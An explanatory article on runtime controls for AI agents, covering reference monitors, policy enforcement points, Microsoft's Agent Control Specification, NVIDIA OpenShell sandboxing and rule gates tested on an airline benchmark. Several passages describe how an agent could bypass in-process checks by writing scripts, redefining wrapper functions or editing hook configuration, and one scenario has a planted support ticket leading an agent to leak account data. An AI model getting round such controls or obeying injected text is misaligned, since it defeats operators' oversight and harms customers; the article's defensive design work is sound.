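# Building guardrails, logging and enforcement into the runtime of AI systems

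## What runtime controls are and why they sit outside the model

Runtime controls are checks, limits and records that ordinary software applies to an AI system while it runs. They sit outside the model, so they can refuse an action, cap an amount or record what happened, regardless of the text the model produces. They matter most for agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action and acts through tools (functions that, for example, query a database, make a payment or send an email). Like a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent with a refund tool can mislead a customer, but it can also pay out money before anyone has looked at the case.

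The ideas behind runtime controls are older than language models. In the early 1970s, computer security specialists worked out what properties a check needs before anyone can rely on it. Network engineers later separated the component that makes a decision from the component that carries it out. Agents add another difficulty because the underlying model may change several times a year.

### One refund request, step by step

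A hypothetical travel company has a customer-service agent with four tools: it can read a booking, cancel a booking, issue a refund and send an email. In this example, the agent handles 500,000 requests a day, and 50 of them, or one in 10,000, would break a company rule if nothing intervened.

A customer asks for a refund because the airline cancelled her flight. Her message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. System and developer instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages and then the model's earlier answers. The prompt also includes descriptions of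 the available tools.

The model's response to this prompt is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The first response is a call to the booking function with the customer's booking number. The model has no connection to the database, so it has only produced text that names a function, and nothing has happened to any booking yet. The harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The second response is a call to the refund function for 420 euros. The harness makes the payment and appends the confirmation. The third response is a message to the customer with no tool call, so the agent loop ends. This run took two tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

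OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the same exchange into five steps, and the application, not the model, carries out the step that executes code. Runtime controls depend on that arrangement. Ordinary program code always runs between the proposed refund and the payment, and the company can put whatever it likes in that code. A control there can be very simple. OpenAI recommends that if the application already knows the order number, the refund function should have no parameter for it and the code should supply the number itself. A model that has confused two customers then cannot submit the wrong order number.

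Software can step in when the customer's message arrives, when the model proposes a tool call, when the tool returns its result, and just before the final answer is sent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets operators register commands, called "hooks", to run at similar fixed points. For a refund, the check before the call matters most because, as Anthropic warns, a hook that runs after a tool call cannot undo it. A check after the call can still keep a card number in the result from reaching the model.

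Anthropic's guide to hooks includes an example that shows all three jobs of runtime controls. It puts two hooks on the same event. One appends every proposed shell command to a log file. The other returns a denial if the command contains "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation. When the model proposes such a command, both hooks run, Claude Code blocks the command, and the log entry remains. The second hook is a guardrail, which is a check on an input, output or action that can allow, change, block or escalate it. Claude Code does the enforcement by withholding the command, and the first hook does the logging. A company can have one of these without the others, but a guardrail is only advisory if no program enforces its verdict, and a company that enforces its rules without logging will struggle to settle a dispute about what its agent did.

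The meaning of "guardrail" varies. Parwani (2026), in *From Guardrails to Governance*, uses it only for filters on language and calls the check between a model's reasoning and its tool calls a control layer. Parwani heads a security product and has a commercial interest in the distinction, but it is real, because approving the wording of a conversation does not authorise a payment.

### What training, instructions and runtime controls can guarantee

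The travel company can also reduce its 50 violations by using a model whose training makes forbidden actions less likely, or by writing its rules into the prompt. Both methods affect which actions the model proposes, while a runtime control determines what happens to an action after the model proposes it.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why instructions and training cannot guarantee that an agent follows its rules. The same agent with the same task may follow a different execution path, or sequence of steps, on each run, so there is no single behaviour to verify before launch. Instructions and training both make violations less likely, but neither can stop an action once the model has proposed it.

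Testing before launch can miss rare violations. Suppose the company tries its agent on 10,000 realistic requests. If the agent commits one violation in every 10,000 requests on average, the chance of seeing none in the test is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. The company could therefore get a clean test result and still have 50 violations a day after launch. If better training and instructions together removed nine in ten of those violations, five a day would remain, or about 1,800 a year.

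That calculation treats violations as random accidents, but some are not. In one scenario from the paper by Kaptein and colleagues, an agent retrieves a support ticket containing an attacker's instructions, follows them and discloses account data. The company's rules and the attacker's text are in the same prompt, and nothing ensures that the model will follow the rules instead of the attacker. Instructions can also get lost in a long session. When the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that this can lose important details.

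Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the software enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. The two are easy to confuse because a prompt often describes the controls. Codex's prompt, for example, describes the file permissions and network access of its sandbox, the restricted environment in which commands run. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, and a reader of the prompt who missed this would think the agent was more restricted than it is.

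A runtime control can give a firmer but narrower guarantee. The rule "No refund above the price of the booking goes through this function" holds for every prompt and every model, provided that the check is correct and refunds have no other route. It does not ensure that the agent does its work well. Removing the email tool stops all email from the agent, but as Kaptein and colleagues observe, permissions of this kind take no account of what the agent did earlier. An agent allowed to read a database and send email could therefore leak the database. A check on actions also cannot prevent harm that occurs without an action, a limit that Taneja and Weber (2026) acknowledge for their own product in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. For example, a check on refunds will not stop the agent from wrongly telling a customer in chat that she needs no visa.

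Training and instructions therefore still matter, because they determine how often a control has to step in. Taneja and Weber expect operators to eventually switch off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action. They also draw a comparison with banks, which verify a customer when the account opens and then screen each transfer as well. They apply it to the registries that vet "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can download, but it also fits the testing of models, because a good test result doesn't guarantee that a model will handle a particular payment correctly months later.

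### The reference monitor

Software checks are not always dependable. Many agent frameworks run their guardrails inside the agent's own process, and Kaptein and colleagues object that an agent able to write code could in principle write code that bypasses those guardrails. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the United States Air Force, gives the standard account of what a dependable check requires.

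The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had focused on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who was authorised to use it and could write and run any kind of program. The defence against such a user had to be in whatever controlled the execution of those programs. An agent poses a similar problem because it holds valid credentials and nobody can guarantee that the model's next output will be safe. The model need not be malicious, since hidden instructions in a ticket can misdirect it.

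The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the travel company's table, the service agent's row would list "read" and "cancel" under "bookings", "send" under "email", and nothing under "staff salaries".

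Anderson attached three conditions to whatever mechanism implements the idea:

- It must always be invoked. If the mechanism steps aside for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two conditions themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that someone can alter gives no assurance.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure. In the second volume of the study, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

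The panel applied the conditions to a computer then in use, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system also failed the condition on tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

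A rule that exists only in a prompt does worse, because no step in the loop has to consult it and other text in the same prompt can override it. The model would have to apply the rule, and nobody can verify its billions of numerical parameters the way they would verify a short program. Attack exercises can't substitute for that verification. Anderson argued that when a team of hired attackers fails, the only conclusion is that the security of the system is unknown. The same is true of a language model that has withstood a week of hostile prompts. The main argument for putting the check outside the model is that a twenty-line rule in a separate program can meet the third condition, while no current language model can.

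Moving the check outside the model is not enough on its own. Taneja and Weber assessed their own gate against Anderson's conditions. The gate runs as a hook on the machine where the agent works. They concede that an agent with shell access could edit the configuration that installs the hook, or reach a tool by a path the hook does not cover. They rate tamper resistance as partly met. They consider "always invoked" satisfied, although the possibility of an uncovered path seems to count against it. The gate keeps signed records that reveal later editing, but these records do not stop an agent from disabling the gate.

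Anderson also listed the idea's assumptions, including reliable identification of users and protected communications. For example, a gate that allows refunds only to the owner of a booking is only as reliable as the login that identifies the customer.

### Decision points, enforcement points and the control plane

A check has two parts, deciding whether to allow an action and holding the action until the decision arrives, and different programs can do them. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) defines a component for each part in computer networks, where routers receive requests to reserve capacity on a link. The policy enforcement point sits on the router and turns an incoming message into a request for a decision. It sends this request to the policy decision point, which applies the rules and returns a decision. The enforcement point then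 accepts or denies the reservation.

In the travel company, the harness can serve as the enforcement point. It intercepts the refund call and sends the agent's identity, the function name, the booking number and the amount to the decision point. It makes the payment only if the decision point approves.

Two details of the network design carry over well to AI agents. Yavatkar and colleagues required the enforcement point to consult the decision point even when a request carried no policy information, so that nobody could avoid the rules by leaving that information out. This is Anderson's first condition applied to networks. They also let the decision point notify the enforcement point later if an earlier decision had changed, which for an agent would mean withdrawing a permission in the middle of a run.

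The two components may run on the same machine or far apart. Yavatkar and colleagues thought a central server suited rules common to a whole network, and a local decision point suited rules that depend on fast-changing local conditions. They also warned of long delays if every router had to query a remote server. At the travel company, a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the booking can run beside the harness because it requires only the booking data, but a daily ceiling on refunds across all agents requires a shared count.

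"Control plane" is a networking term too. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the functions that decide how network devices should forward packets of data and push those decisions down to the devices. The forwarding plane, also called the data plane, handles the packets on the devices. Engineers were discussing this separation before 1998, for telephone signalling and other systems. It is attractive because an operator can change the behaviour of many devices through software, without reworking each one.

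With agents, tool calls take the place of packets, and the control plane is the shared service that holds identities, rules, approvals and stop switches for many agents and distributes them to the enforcement points. The term is used more loosely for agents than for networks. Haleplidis and colleagues distinguish a management plane, which monitors, configures and maintains the devices, and some of what an agent's control plane holds would belong there. The travel company gets the same practical benefit as a network operator. When it lowers its refund limit, it changes one rule in one place, and every enforcement point receives the new limit without any change to the model or its prompt.

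## Choosing where to intercept an agent's actions

Before the travel company writes any rules, it must decide when in the agent loop checks run and which software runs them. The Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft (2026) released as open source on 2 June, standardises when checks run but leaves the choice of software to whoever runs the agent. That choice largely determines which actions can bypass the checks.

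### Eight points in the loop

Microsoft says its customers had been combining classifiers, validations and custom checks throughout their code. Rules were spread across prompts, application code and the extension points of agent frameworks, the code libraries that developers use to build agents. Each framework has its own extension points, so a company with three frameworks had to write the same rule three times, and its security team had no single place to review the result. General-purpose rule engines solved only part of the problem, because they evaluate structured data but don't determine when in an agent's run to evaluate it or what data to collect first. ACS adds both. Its core is a manifest, a configuration file that lists when checks run, what data each check receives and which rules it applies.

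The eight interception points form four pairs. The first pair covers the session, with a check at startup that can examine the agent's configuration and a check at shutdown that can examine the closing state for the audit record. The second pair covers the request, checking the customer's message before the model receives it and the final answer before it is sent. The other two pairs come before and after each model call, and before and after each tool call. The refund run described earlier, with three model responses and two tool calls, would pass through 14 checks if the company used all eight points. Most companies will want fewer, and the manifest lists only the points in use.

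At each point the host, Microsoft's word for the harness, hands ACS a snapshot of the current state. ACS turns the snapshot into a standard input for the rule engine. For the 420-euro refund, that input would contain:

- the name of the interception point, here "before a tool call"
- the policy target, which is the thing under evaluation: the booking number and the amount
- the snapshot itself, with whatever the host reports about the user, earlier tool calls and approvals
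- annotations, which are findings from classifiers or other services that ran before the rules
- facts about the tool, such as its name and clearance level.

A rule can therefore compare the amount directly with a number, without interpreting any text. ACS keeps no memory between calls, so the same manifest, snapshot and annotations always produce the same verdict. But this also means that a rule can take account of an earlier refund only if the harness includes it in the snapshot. If a language model supplies one of the annotations, the verdict is repeatable only for a given answer from that model.

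At launch there were four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed but records or shows a warning, and "deny" blocks it. "Escalate" sends the action to an approver, such as a supervisor at the travel company, and the host must block the action if no approver is available.

### The email example, from manifest to denial

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a small agent that must not email certain outsiders. The agent's manifest points to a folder of rules in Rego, the language of the rule engine Open Policy Agent. The manifest attaches those rules to the points before and after a tool call, and specifies where in the snapshot to find the tool's name and arguments. It also declares one tool, "send_email", with the clearance "internal".

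The host program passes its email function to an ACS routine, "run_tool", instead of calling it directly, together with a message addressed to partner@example.net. ACS assembles the structured input and evaluates the rules. The denial rule applies when the check takes place before a tool call, the tool is "send_email", and the recipient's address ends in "@example.net". All three conditions hold, so the verdict is "deny", with the reason code "external_recipient_blocked". The routine raises an error in the host program, and the email function never runs.

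The tutorial's default verdict is "allow", so a message to customer@example.com goes out. This default is fine for a demonstration but weak as a rule, because an email to any other outside domain would also go out. A company that wanted to keep email internal would allow its own domains and deny all others.

ACS is fail-closed, meaning it denies an action when the check itself breaks. In the tutorial, the reader points the manifest at a nonexistent field and reruns the program. ACS cannot find the tool's name, so it returns a denial with a reason code reserved for runtime errors. Malformed manifests and rule engine failures have the same result. Failing closed protects the company against a broken check, but not against gaps in a working check's rules or a host that never requests a verdict.

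The specification changed almost at once. By 8 June, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* described a variant in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a wider package for running agents. The variant adds a fifth verdict, "transform", which replaces the original's separate redaction effects. In the tutorial, an email containing a tracking number gets this verdict, and the host sends a version with the number removed. The variant also accepts rules in a second language, Cedar, lets verdicts carry evidence, and adds a section to the manifest for approvers. The eight points stayed the same, but a host written for four verdicts needs an update, because if it treats an unknown verdict as permission, it will send the email with the tracking number still in it. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* labels the variant a public preview and warns that details may change before general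 release, so a company that adopts it should pin the version it uses and test each upgrade.

### Five places for the enforcement point

ACS is a policy decision point. In Microsoft's tutorial, the application enforces ACS's decisions, and the enforcement point is a wrapper in the same Python program as the email function. Any other line in that program could call the function directly, without ACS evaluating the call. A company can put the enforcement point in at least four other places.

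| Place | What it sees | What it cannot see | Actions that never reach it | Dependence on the framework or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | Tool name, arguments, user, conversation, earlier calls | What a tool or script does once it is running | Direct function calls; the separate steps of a script | Needs an adapter for each framework; works with any model |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Calls and results from every agent connected to it | The conversation, unless the harness forwards it | Local file and shell operations; direct connections to a service | Needs agents to use its protocol; works with any model |
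| Proxy on outgoing network traffic | Destination and, in some products, the calling program and parts of the request | Why the agent is making the request; the content of traffic it does not decrypt | Changes to local files; tools that run elsewhere | None |
| Operating-system sandbox | File access, processes, requests to the operating system | The business meaning of an action | Effects inside remote services; tools that run outside the sandbox | None, but it needs a suitable operating system |
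| The tool itself | Final arguments and the company's actual records, for every caller | The conversation; what the agent did with other tools | The same effect through a different tool | None |

A wrapper has the most context. One common form is the "middleware" in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which lets developers intercept and change an agent's behaviour at every stage (Microsoft, 2026). A rule such as "cancel a booking only after the customer has confirmed" is fairly easy to enforce there, because the confirmation is in the conversation. A network proxy would receive only a request to the booking system.

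The *Agent Control Field Guide* from Geordie, a company that sells agent security, defines a gateway as the network or API boundary where an agent's traffic leaves for tools, data or the outside world. A gateway can serve agents built with different frameworks if they all use the same protocol. The usual candidate is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools on separate servers. But when an agent deletes a file on its own machine, no traffic passes through the gateway. In its work on tracking sensitive data, Microsoft checks actions in the client, the program that runs the agent loop. A check there covers shell commands and file operations as well as tools on remote MCP servers. But every client then needs the check, so enforcement again depends on the agent's software.

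Checks in the tool itself can use the most reliable data but have the least context. The travel company's payment service has records of what the customer paid and how much the company has already refunded, and its refund limit applies equally to the agent, a second agent and an employee's script. But the service cannot detect that a refund request followed an attacker's message in a support ticket. A company can also add such checks only to tools it controls. An outside email provider, for example, is unlikely to build in the travel company's rules about recipients.

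The checks at all five places inspect actions, so a new model doesn't directly break any of them, but it can change how much they catch. If the old model always sent email through the email tool and the new one usually writes a short script instead, the wrapper intercepts fewer emails, even though nobody has changed the wrapper or its rules.

### Why running code weakens a check in the same process

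Suppose the company gives its agent a fifth tool that runs Python programs, so that the agent can compare fares. The wrapper now receives a single call whose argument is a program. It could search the program's text for forbidden operations, but a program can build an address or a command while it runs, so its text may not show what it will do.

Once the program is running, its actions are no longer tool calls. If it runs inside the agent's own process, it can call the email function without going through the wrapper. It can also replace the wrapper with a version that approves everything, since Python lets running code redefine functions. If it runs in a separate process but under the same user account, it may still be able to read the email password and contact the mail server itself, or delete the rule from the manifest. Ableidinger (2026), in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*,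 points out that an agent process on a laptop typically inherits all of its user's access, often including the whole network, the file system and credentials in memory.

If the email tool denies a model's request to send an itinerary, the model may write a mail script simply because that is the obvious next thing to try. NVIDIA (2026) similarly describes agents as goal-oriented and liable not to put safety first, and concludes that "an agent cannot govern itself."

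The wrapper is still worth having because it has context and stops ordinary mistakes with little overhead. But if the agent can run code, the wrapper fails Anderson's condition that a check be tamper-proof. The company must enforce the limits it depends on somewhere the agent's code cannot change them.

### NVIDIA OpenShell: a sandbox and a network proxy

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents, combines two of the placements, the operating-system sandbox and the network proxy. Its "supervisor" checks outgoing requests. Its "gateway" is the control plane that manages many sandboxes and their policies, not a tool gateway in the sense used above. Its policy prover checks the policies themselves.

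The sandbox relies on features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* (June 2026 version) explains them in detail. By default, the agent can read system folders, write only to its working folders, and access no other paths. It runs as an ordinary user without administrator rights, and filters block operating-system calls that could help it escape or inspect other processes. According to the guide, these controls remain in place when the agent runs code it has generated or starts further processes. The controls therefore deal with the script that defeated the wrapper, at least for files and processes.

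OpenShell gives each sandbox its own isolated network whose only exit is the proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still cannot connect to anything else. The proxy refuses every connection unless a rule lists the destination, the port and the program making the request. In NVIDIA's example policy, pip, a tool that installs Python packages, can reach the package index pypi.org but not GitHub, while Claude Code can reach GitHub but not pypi.org. The proxy fingerprints each program when it first connects, and refuses the connection if someone swaps the program later in the session.

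OpenShell also keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The agent holds only a placeholder, and the supervisor substitutes the real credential after the request passes its checks. A script that copies everything it can read would therefore get a placeholder that is useless outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's documentation describes several limits that matter when choosing where to intercept an agent's actions. Unless the operator turns on inspection, the proxy checks where a connection goes and then relays whatever is sent. NVIDIA warns that an agent can send files, credentials or conversation history to any host it is allowed to reach. With inspection on, the proxy decrypts the traffic and can, for example, allow reads and block writes on the same service. For ordinary web services, its rules match the request type and path. A refund amount is normally in the request body, so such a rule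 can't distinguish a refund of 420 euros from one of 42,000 euros.

Two defaults in the June guide could also mislead an operator. First, the inspection rules start in "audit" mode, in which the proxy logs a violation but still forwards the request. NVIDIA recommends starting this way, because a rule that blocks legitimate traffic would interrupt the agent's work, and switching to enforcement once the logs look right. This is sensible, but a company that forgets to switch logs violations without blocking them. Second, if the kernel is too old to support the file restrictions, the sandbox fails open, which means it starts without them and issues a high-severity alert. The operator has to choose a stricter setting to make it refuse to start.

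Some restrictions are also easier to change than others while an agent is running. NVIDIA's OpenShell lets operators alter network rules during a run, but locks file and process restrictions when it creates the sandbox. An operator who wants to withdraw access to a folder has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. When the agent requests an unlisted network destination, OpenShell blocks the request and prompts an operator for approval. Each approval lasts for the life of that sandbox, so a hurried operator could turn a narrow policy into a wide one within an afternoon.

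The design has moved towards stronger separation. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor that ran inside every sandbox workload. In the October description, the supervisor runs completely separately from the sandbox, so a program that takes over the sandbox does not automatically control the checks. NVIDIA also offers monitoring on BlueField-4, a separate chip that it sells, and says this can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. In the French trade press, LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) judged that the cost and management effort currently look substantial. They may well be excessive for an agent with four narrow tools and no ability to run code.

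### Red Hat: containment, identity and governance

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, published its own design in September 2026. Ableidinger organises it under the headings of containment, identity and governance. For containment, a sandbox and a network proxy restrict what an agent can reach.

Containment needs to be combined with identity checks because a sandbox can restrict access by program and file, but not by customer. Two customers' requests may run through the same program to the same booking system, so a rule based on programs and destinations would treat them alike. To stop one customer from cancelling another's flight, the company has to pass a verified customer identity along with the tool call, and a component with access to the booking data has to check it. Containment only keeps the agent out of the wrong systems, and most of the mistakes that customers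 notice will happen in systems it is allowed to use.

Red Hat is also integrating OpenShell into its Red Hat AI platform. Red Hat offers to connect a customer's own agent to security policies, sandboxes and gateways. The customer can then change the agent, including its framework and model, and keep the surrounding controls. But the platform cannot supply the travel company's refund rule, which depends on booking data that only the travel company has.

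### Placing the checks for the travel company

The travel company's agent has four tools and, for now, cannot run code. A reasonable placement is as follows:

- **Read a booking:** in the booking system, which can compare the booking's owner with the logged-in customer, whichever program is asking.
- **Cancel a booking:** in the harness, because only the conversation shows whether the customer has confirmed, with the ownership check in the booking system as a second barrier.
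- **Issue a refund:** in the payment service, which holds the price and the earlier refunds and which every payment has to pass through.
- **Send an email:** in a gateway that alone holds the mail password, because the company cannot change the outside provider, and the gateway can see both the recipient and the text.

If the company later adds the tool for running Python, the confirmation rule in the harness becomes much easier to bypass. The Python code should run in a sandbox without credentials for any of the four services, behind a proxy that denies direct connections to them. Cancellations would also need a confirmation that is harder to forge than a line in the conversation, such as a one-time code that the booking system itself sends to the customer and verifies.

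The company still has to test whether every route to each tool passes through a check. For each tool, an engineer lists the ways of producing its effect: a normal tool call, a direct call to the underlying function, a web request to the service, a script if the agent can run one, and any other tool with the same effect. The engineer then attempts one forbidden action by each route, in a test copy of the system with the agent's permissions. For a refund tool, the action could be refunding 421 euros on a booking that cost 420. The engineer writes these attempts by hand because a model asked to make them might refuse, and it would then look as if the control had blocked the action.

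The engineer should pair each forbidden attempt with one that should succeed, such as a refund of exactly 420 euros by the normal route. Otherwise a broken network connection could be mistaken for working enforcement. The engineer should also check the payment records and not only the control's log, because a proxy in audit mode can log a violation and still let the payment through. Finally, the engineer stops each checking component in turn and repeats the forbidden attempts. If a forbidden refund goes through while the check is down, that route is fail-open.

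Such a test covers only the routes somebody thought of. OpenShell's policy prover can help with network and service permissions. It either proves that the permissions it models stay within a set boundary or produces a concrete action that exceeds that boundary, but it can't check permissions missing from its model. The company can reduce the remaining risk by listing every credential that the payment service accepts and who holds it. If the agent's environment holds no credential that works without the check, an unforeseen route is much less likely to end in a payment.

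## Writing rules for single actions

Once the travel company has decided where its checks run, it needs rules that a program can apply without interpreting anything. The simplest check is a gate, which applies a fixed rule to one proposed tool call without calling a model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate can read records but never changes them. If it rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result.

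### From a policy sentence to a gate

The benchmark tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy, includes an airline with a typical cancellation rule. A customer may cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if she is flying business class, or if her travel insurance covers her reason. If she has already flown part of the trip, the agent must refuse and transfer her to a human. As a gate, the rule looks like this:

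```
function cancellation_gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool is not "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW
    r = state.reservations[args.reservation_id]
    if r is missing or incomplete:
        return REJECT "no usable reservation record"
    if any flight in r has departed:
        return REJECT "partly flown: transfer to a human"
    if state.now - r.booked_at <= 24 hours
       or the airline has cancelled a flight in r
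       or r.cabin is "business"
       or r.has_insurance:
        return ALLOW
    return REJECT "not eligible for cancellation"
```

Most of the work in writing a rule is deciding where each fact comes from. The booking time is in the reservation record and the current time comes from the system clock, so a customer who falsely claims to have booked this morning cannot change the verdict. Her reason for cancelling, however, appears only in the conversation. The gate above checks only that she has insurance, so it will let an insured customer cancel for a reason the insurance doesn't cover. The company could accept that gap or send insured cancellations to a supervisor. It could also add a "reason" argument to the tool, but then the model would supply the fact used to approve or reject its own request.

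The code also settles questions that the sentence left open, such as whether a whole four-leg trip qualifies if the airline cancels one leg. In this version it does. An employee would have judged each case, but the gate applies one answer to every customer, so the policy's owner, not the programmer, should choose that answer.

### What Rego and Cedar add

A dedicated rule language keeps the company's gates out of the application code and specifies how several rules combine. The company could instead write all its gates in Python.

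In Rego, the language used in Microsoft's email example, the rule writer states the conditions for a verdict and the engine works out how to evaluate them. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that all the conditions inside a rule must hold, but only one of several rules with the same name has to. The four grounds for cancelling could therefore be written as four short rules named "eligible", and a fifth ground could be added with one more rule.

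A Rego condition that refers to a missing value is "undefined", and the rule that contains it usually produces nothing. This is safe for an "allow" rule, but it means a "deny" rule will fail to deny. In one of Open Policy Agent's examples, a deny rule includes the user's name in its error message. With one of the two ways of building that message, a missing name prevents the denial, even though the decision doesn't depend on the name.

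Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a stricter form. Cedar decides whether a principal may take an action on a resource in a given context, and each rule either permits or forbids. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies this to agents by putting the tool's arguments in the context. A request fails unless some rule permits it, and a single matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". AWS has used automated reasoning to prove both properties and to prove that the order of the rules makes no difference. A reviewer who reads "forbid refunds above the booking price" therefore knows that no "permit" elsewhere can override it.

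But Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, so a "forbid" that breaks on a missing price will not block the refund. The designers did not want one faulty rule among a hundred to shut down an application. Cedar reports such errors with its decision, and the travel company's payment code should refuse the refund when it receives one. The company can also write the rule as a permission, "permit a refund if the amount is at most the price", so that the rule does not permit a refund when the price is missing. For the same reason, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) prefer preconditions to prohibitions for confirmations and authorisations in *NOMOS*, a compiler that turns policy documents into gates.

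In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved that their evaluator applies each rule exactly as formally defined, and it denies a call whenever evidence is missing. The proof does not cover whether the rule matches the company's policy. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, but the evaluator would still enforce any remaining mistakes.

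### Which rules a gate can decide

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the tau2-bench airline policy into 43 requirements and classifies them by the information a check would need to decide each one. Fourteen, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, need only the arguments of the call. Another 10, such as the ban on changing basic-economy flights, also need a stored record. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on the conversation. A gate with access to the database can therefore decide 24 of the 43, or 56 per cent. Other policies will have a different mix.

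The 19 include some of the most important rules, such as obtaining an explicit "yes" before any change. Kang and colleagues show why better code cannot help a check that receives only the call. A booking call can be identical whether or not the customer said "yes", so the check must be wrong in one of the two cases.

The company can sometimes make such a rule decidable by creating the missing record. In the design by Sankar and colleagues, the customer confirms the action on a screen outside the model's control, and the software stores a confirmation that is valid once, for that exact action and arguments. The one-time code suggested earlier for cancellations would work the same way. Some requirements, such as "confirm the facts before offering compensation", will still need a person or a model to judge them. Rules about the agent's earlier actions need a record of the run.

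### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on all 50 airline tasks in tau2-bench. The tools in these tasks accept calls that the airline's policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for example, may check only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive OpenAI model, and had the full policy in its instructions. In 78 per cent of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had raised an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have had no reason to look further.

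The researchers added four gates, which covered ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not yet read. They ran each task five times with the gates and five times without. Success rose from 74 of 250 runs (29.6 per cent) without the gates to 105 (42.0 per cent) with them, and the share of tasks that succeeded all five times rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A replication with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

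If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly in tasks where they blocked something. They did so in 26 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. In the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Weighting each group by its share of the tasks gives the total:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points.

A gate that rejects nothing sends nothing to the agent, so it cannot have caused the 5-point rise. Chance may explain the rise, and the sorting may also have contributed, because a task counted as "never blocked" only if the agent avoided detectable violations in all its gated runs, which favours tasks where those runs went well. But sorting can only shift the gain between the groups, and the overall gain held up in the replication.

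The evidence is weaker for gpt-5.2, a much stronger model that OpenAI has since superseded. Success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody repeated the test. The model still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates fired in 18 tasks. Success rose from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent in those tasks and fell by 2.5 points in the other 32. In three of the 18 tasks, the model did worse than it had without the gates.

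Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks. Their replication varied the random seeds but not the tasks. The gain depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. On eight tasks selected for this kind of failure, it was 30 points.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) supports the general finding with a separate experiment, in which a model compiled 16 rules from the same airline policy. With the gate, an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B improved from 39 to 54 per cent. An agent on the smaller Qwen3.6-35B went from 73.0 to 75.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the gate, the larger model made a forbidden change in 24 per cent of its runs and the smaller one in 3.5 per cent. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted calls, such as the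 wrong flight, which these rules could not detect.

Gates also add little where the tools already check calls. The retail tools in tau2-bench reject many forbidden calls, and successful runs fell from 40 to 37 of 64 when Reddy and colleagues added gates. A drop this small could be chance, but much of it came from a coding mistake that made a gate block corrected retries the tool would have accepted. This supports the earlier choice to put the refund limit only in the payment service.

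### Wrong blocks and failed recoveries

Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counts as correct if the reference solution does not make that call, and precision is the share of blocks that are correct. They audited the four gates this way, along with a fifth that they did not adopt.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision | Change in success without the gate |
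|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy (not adopted) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

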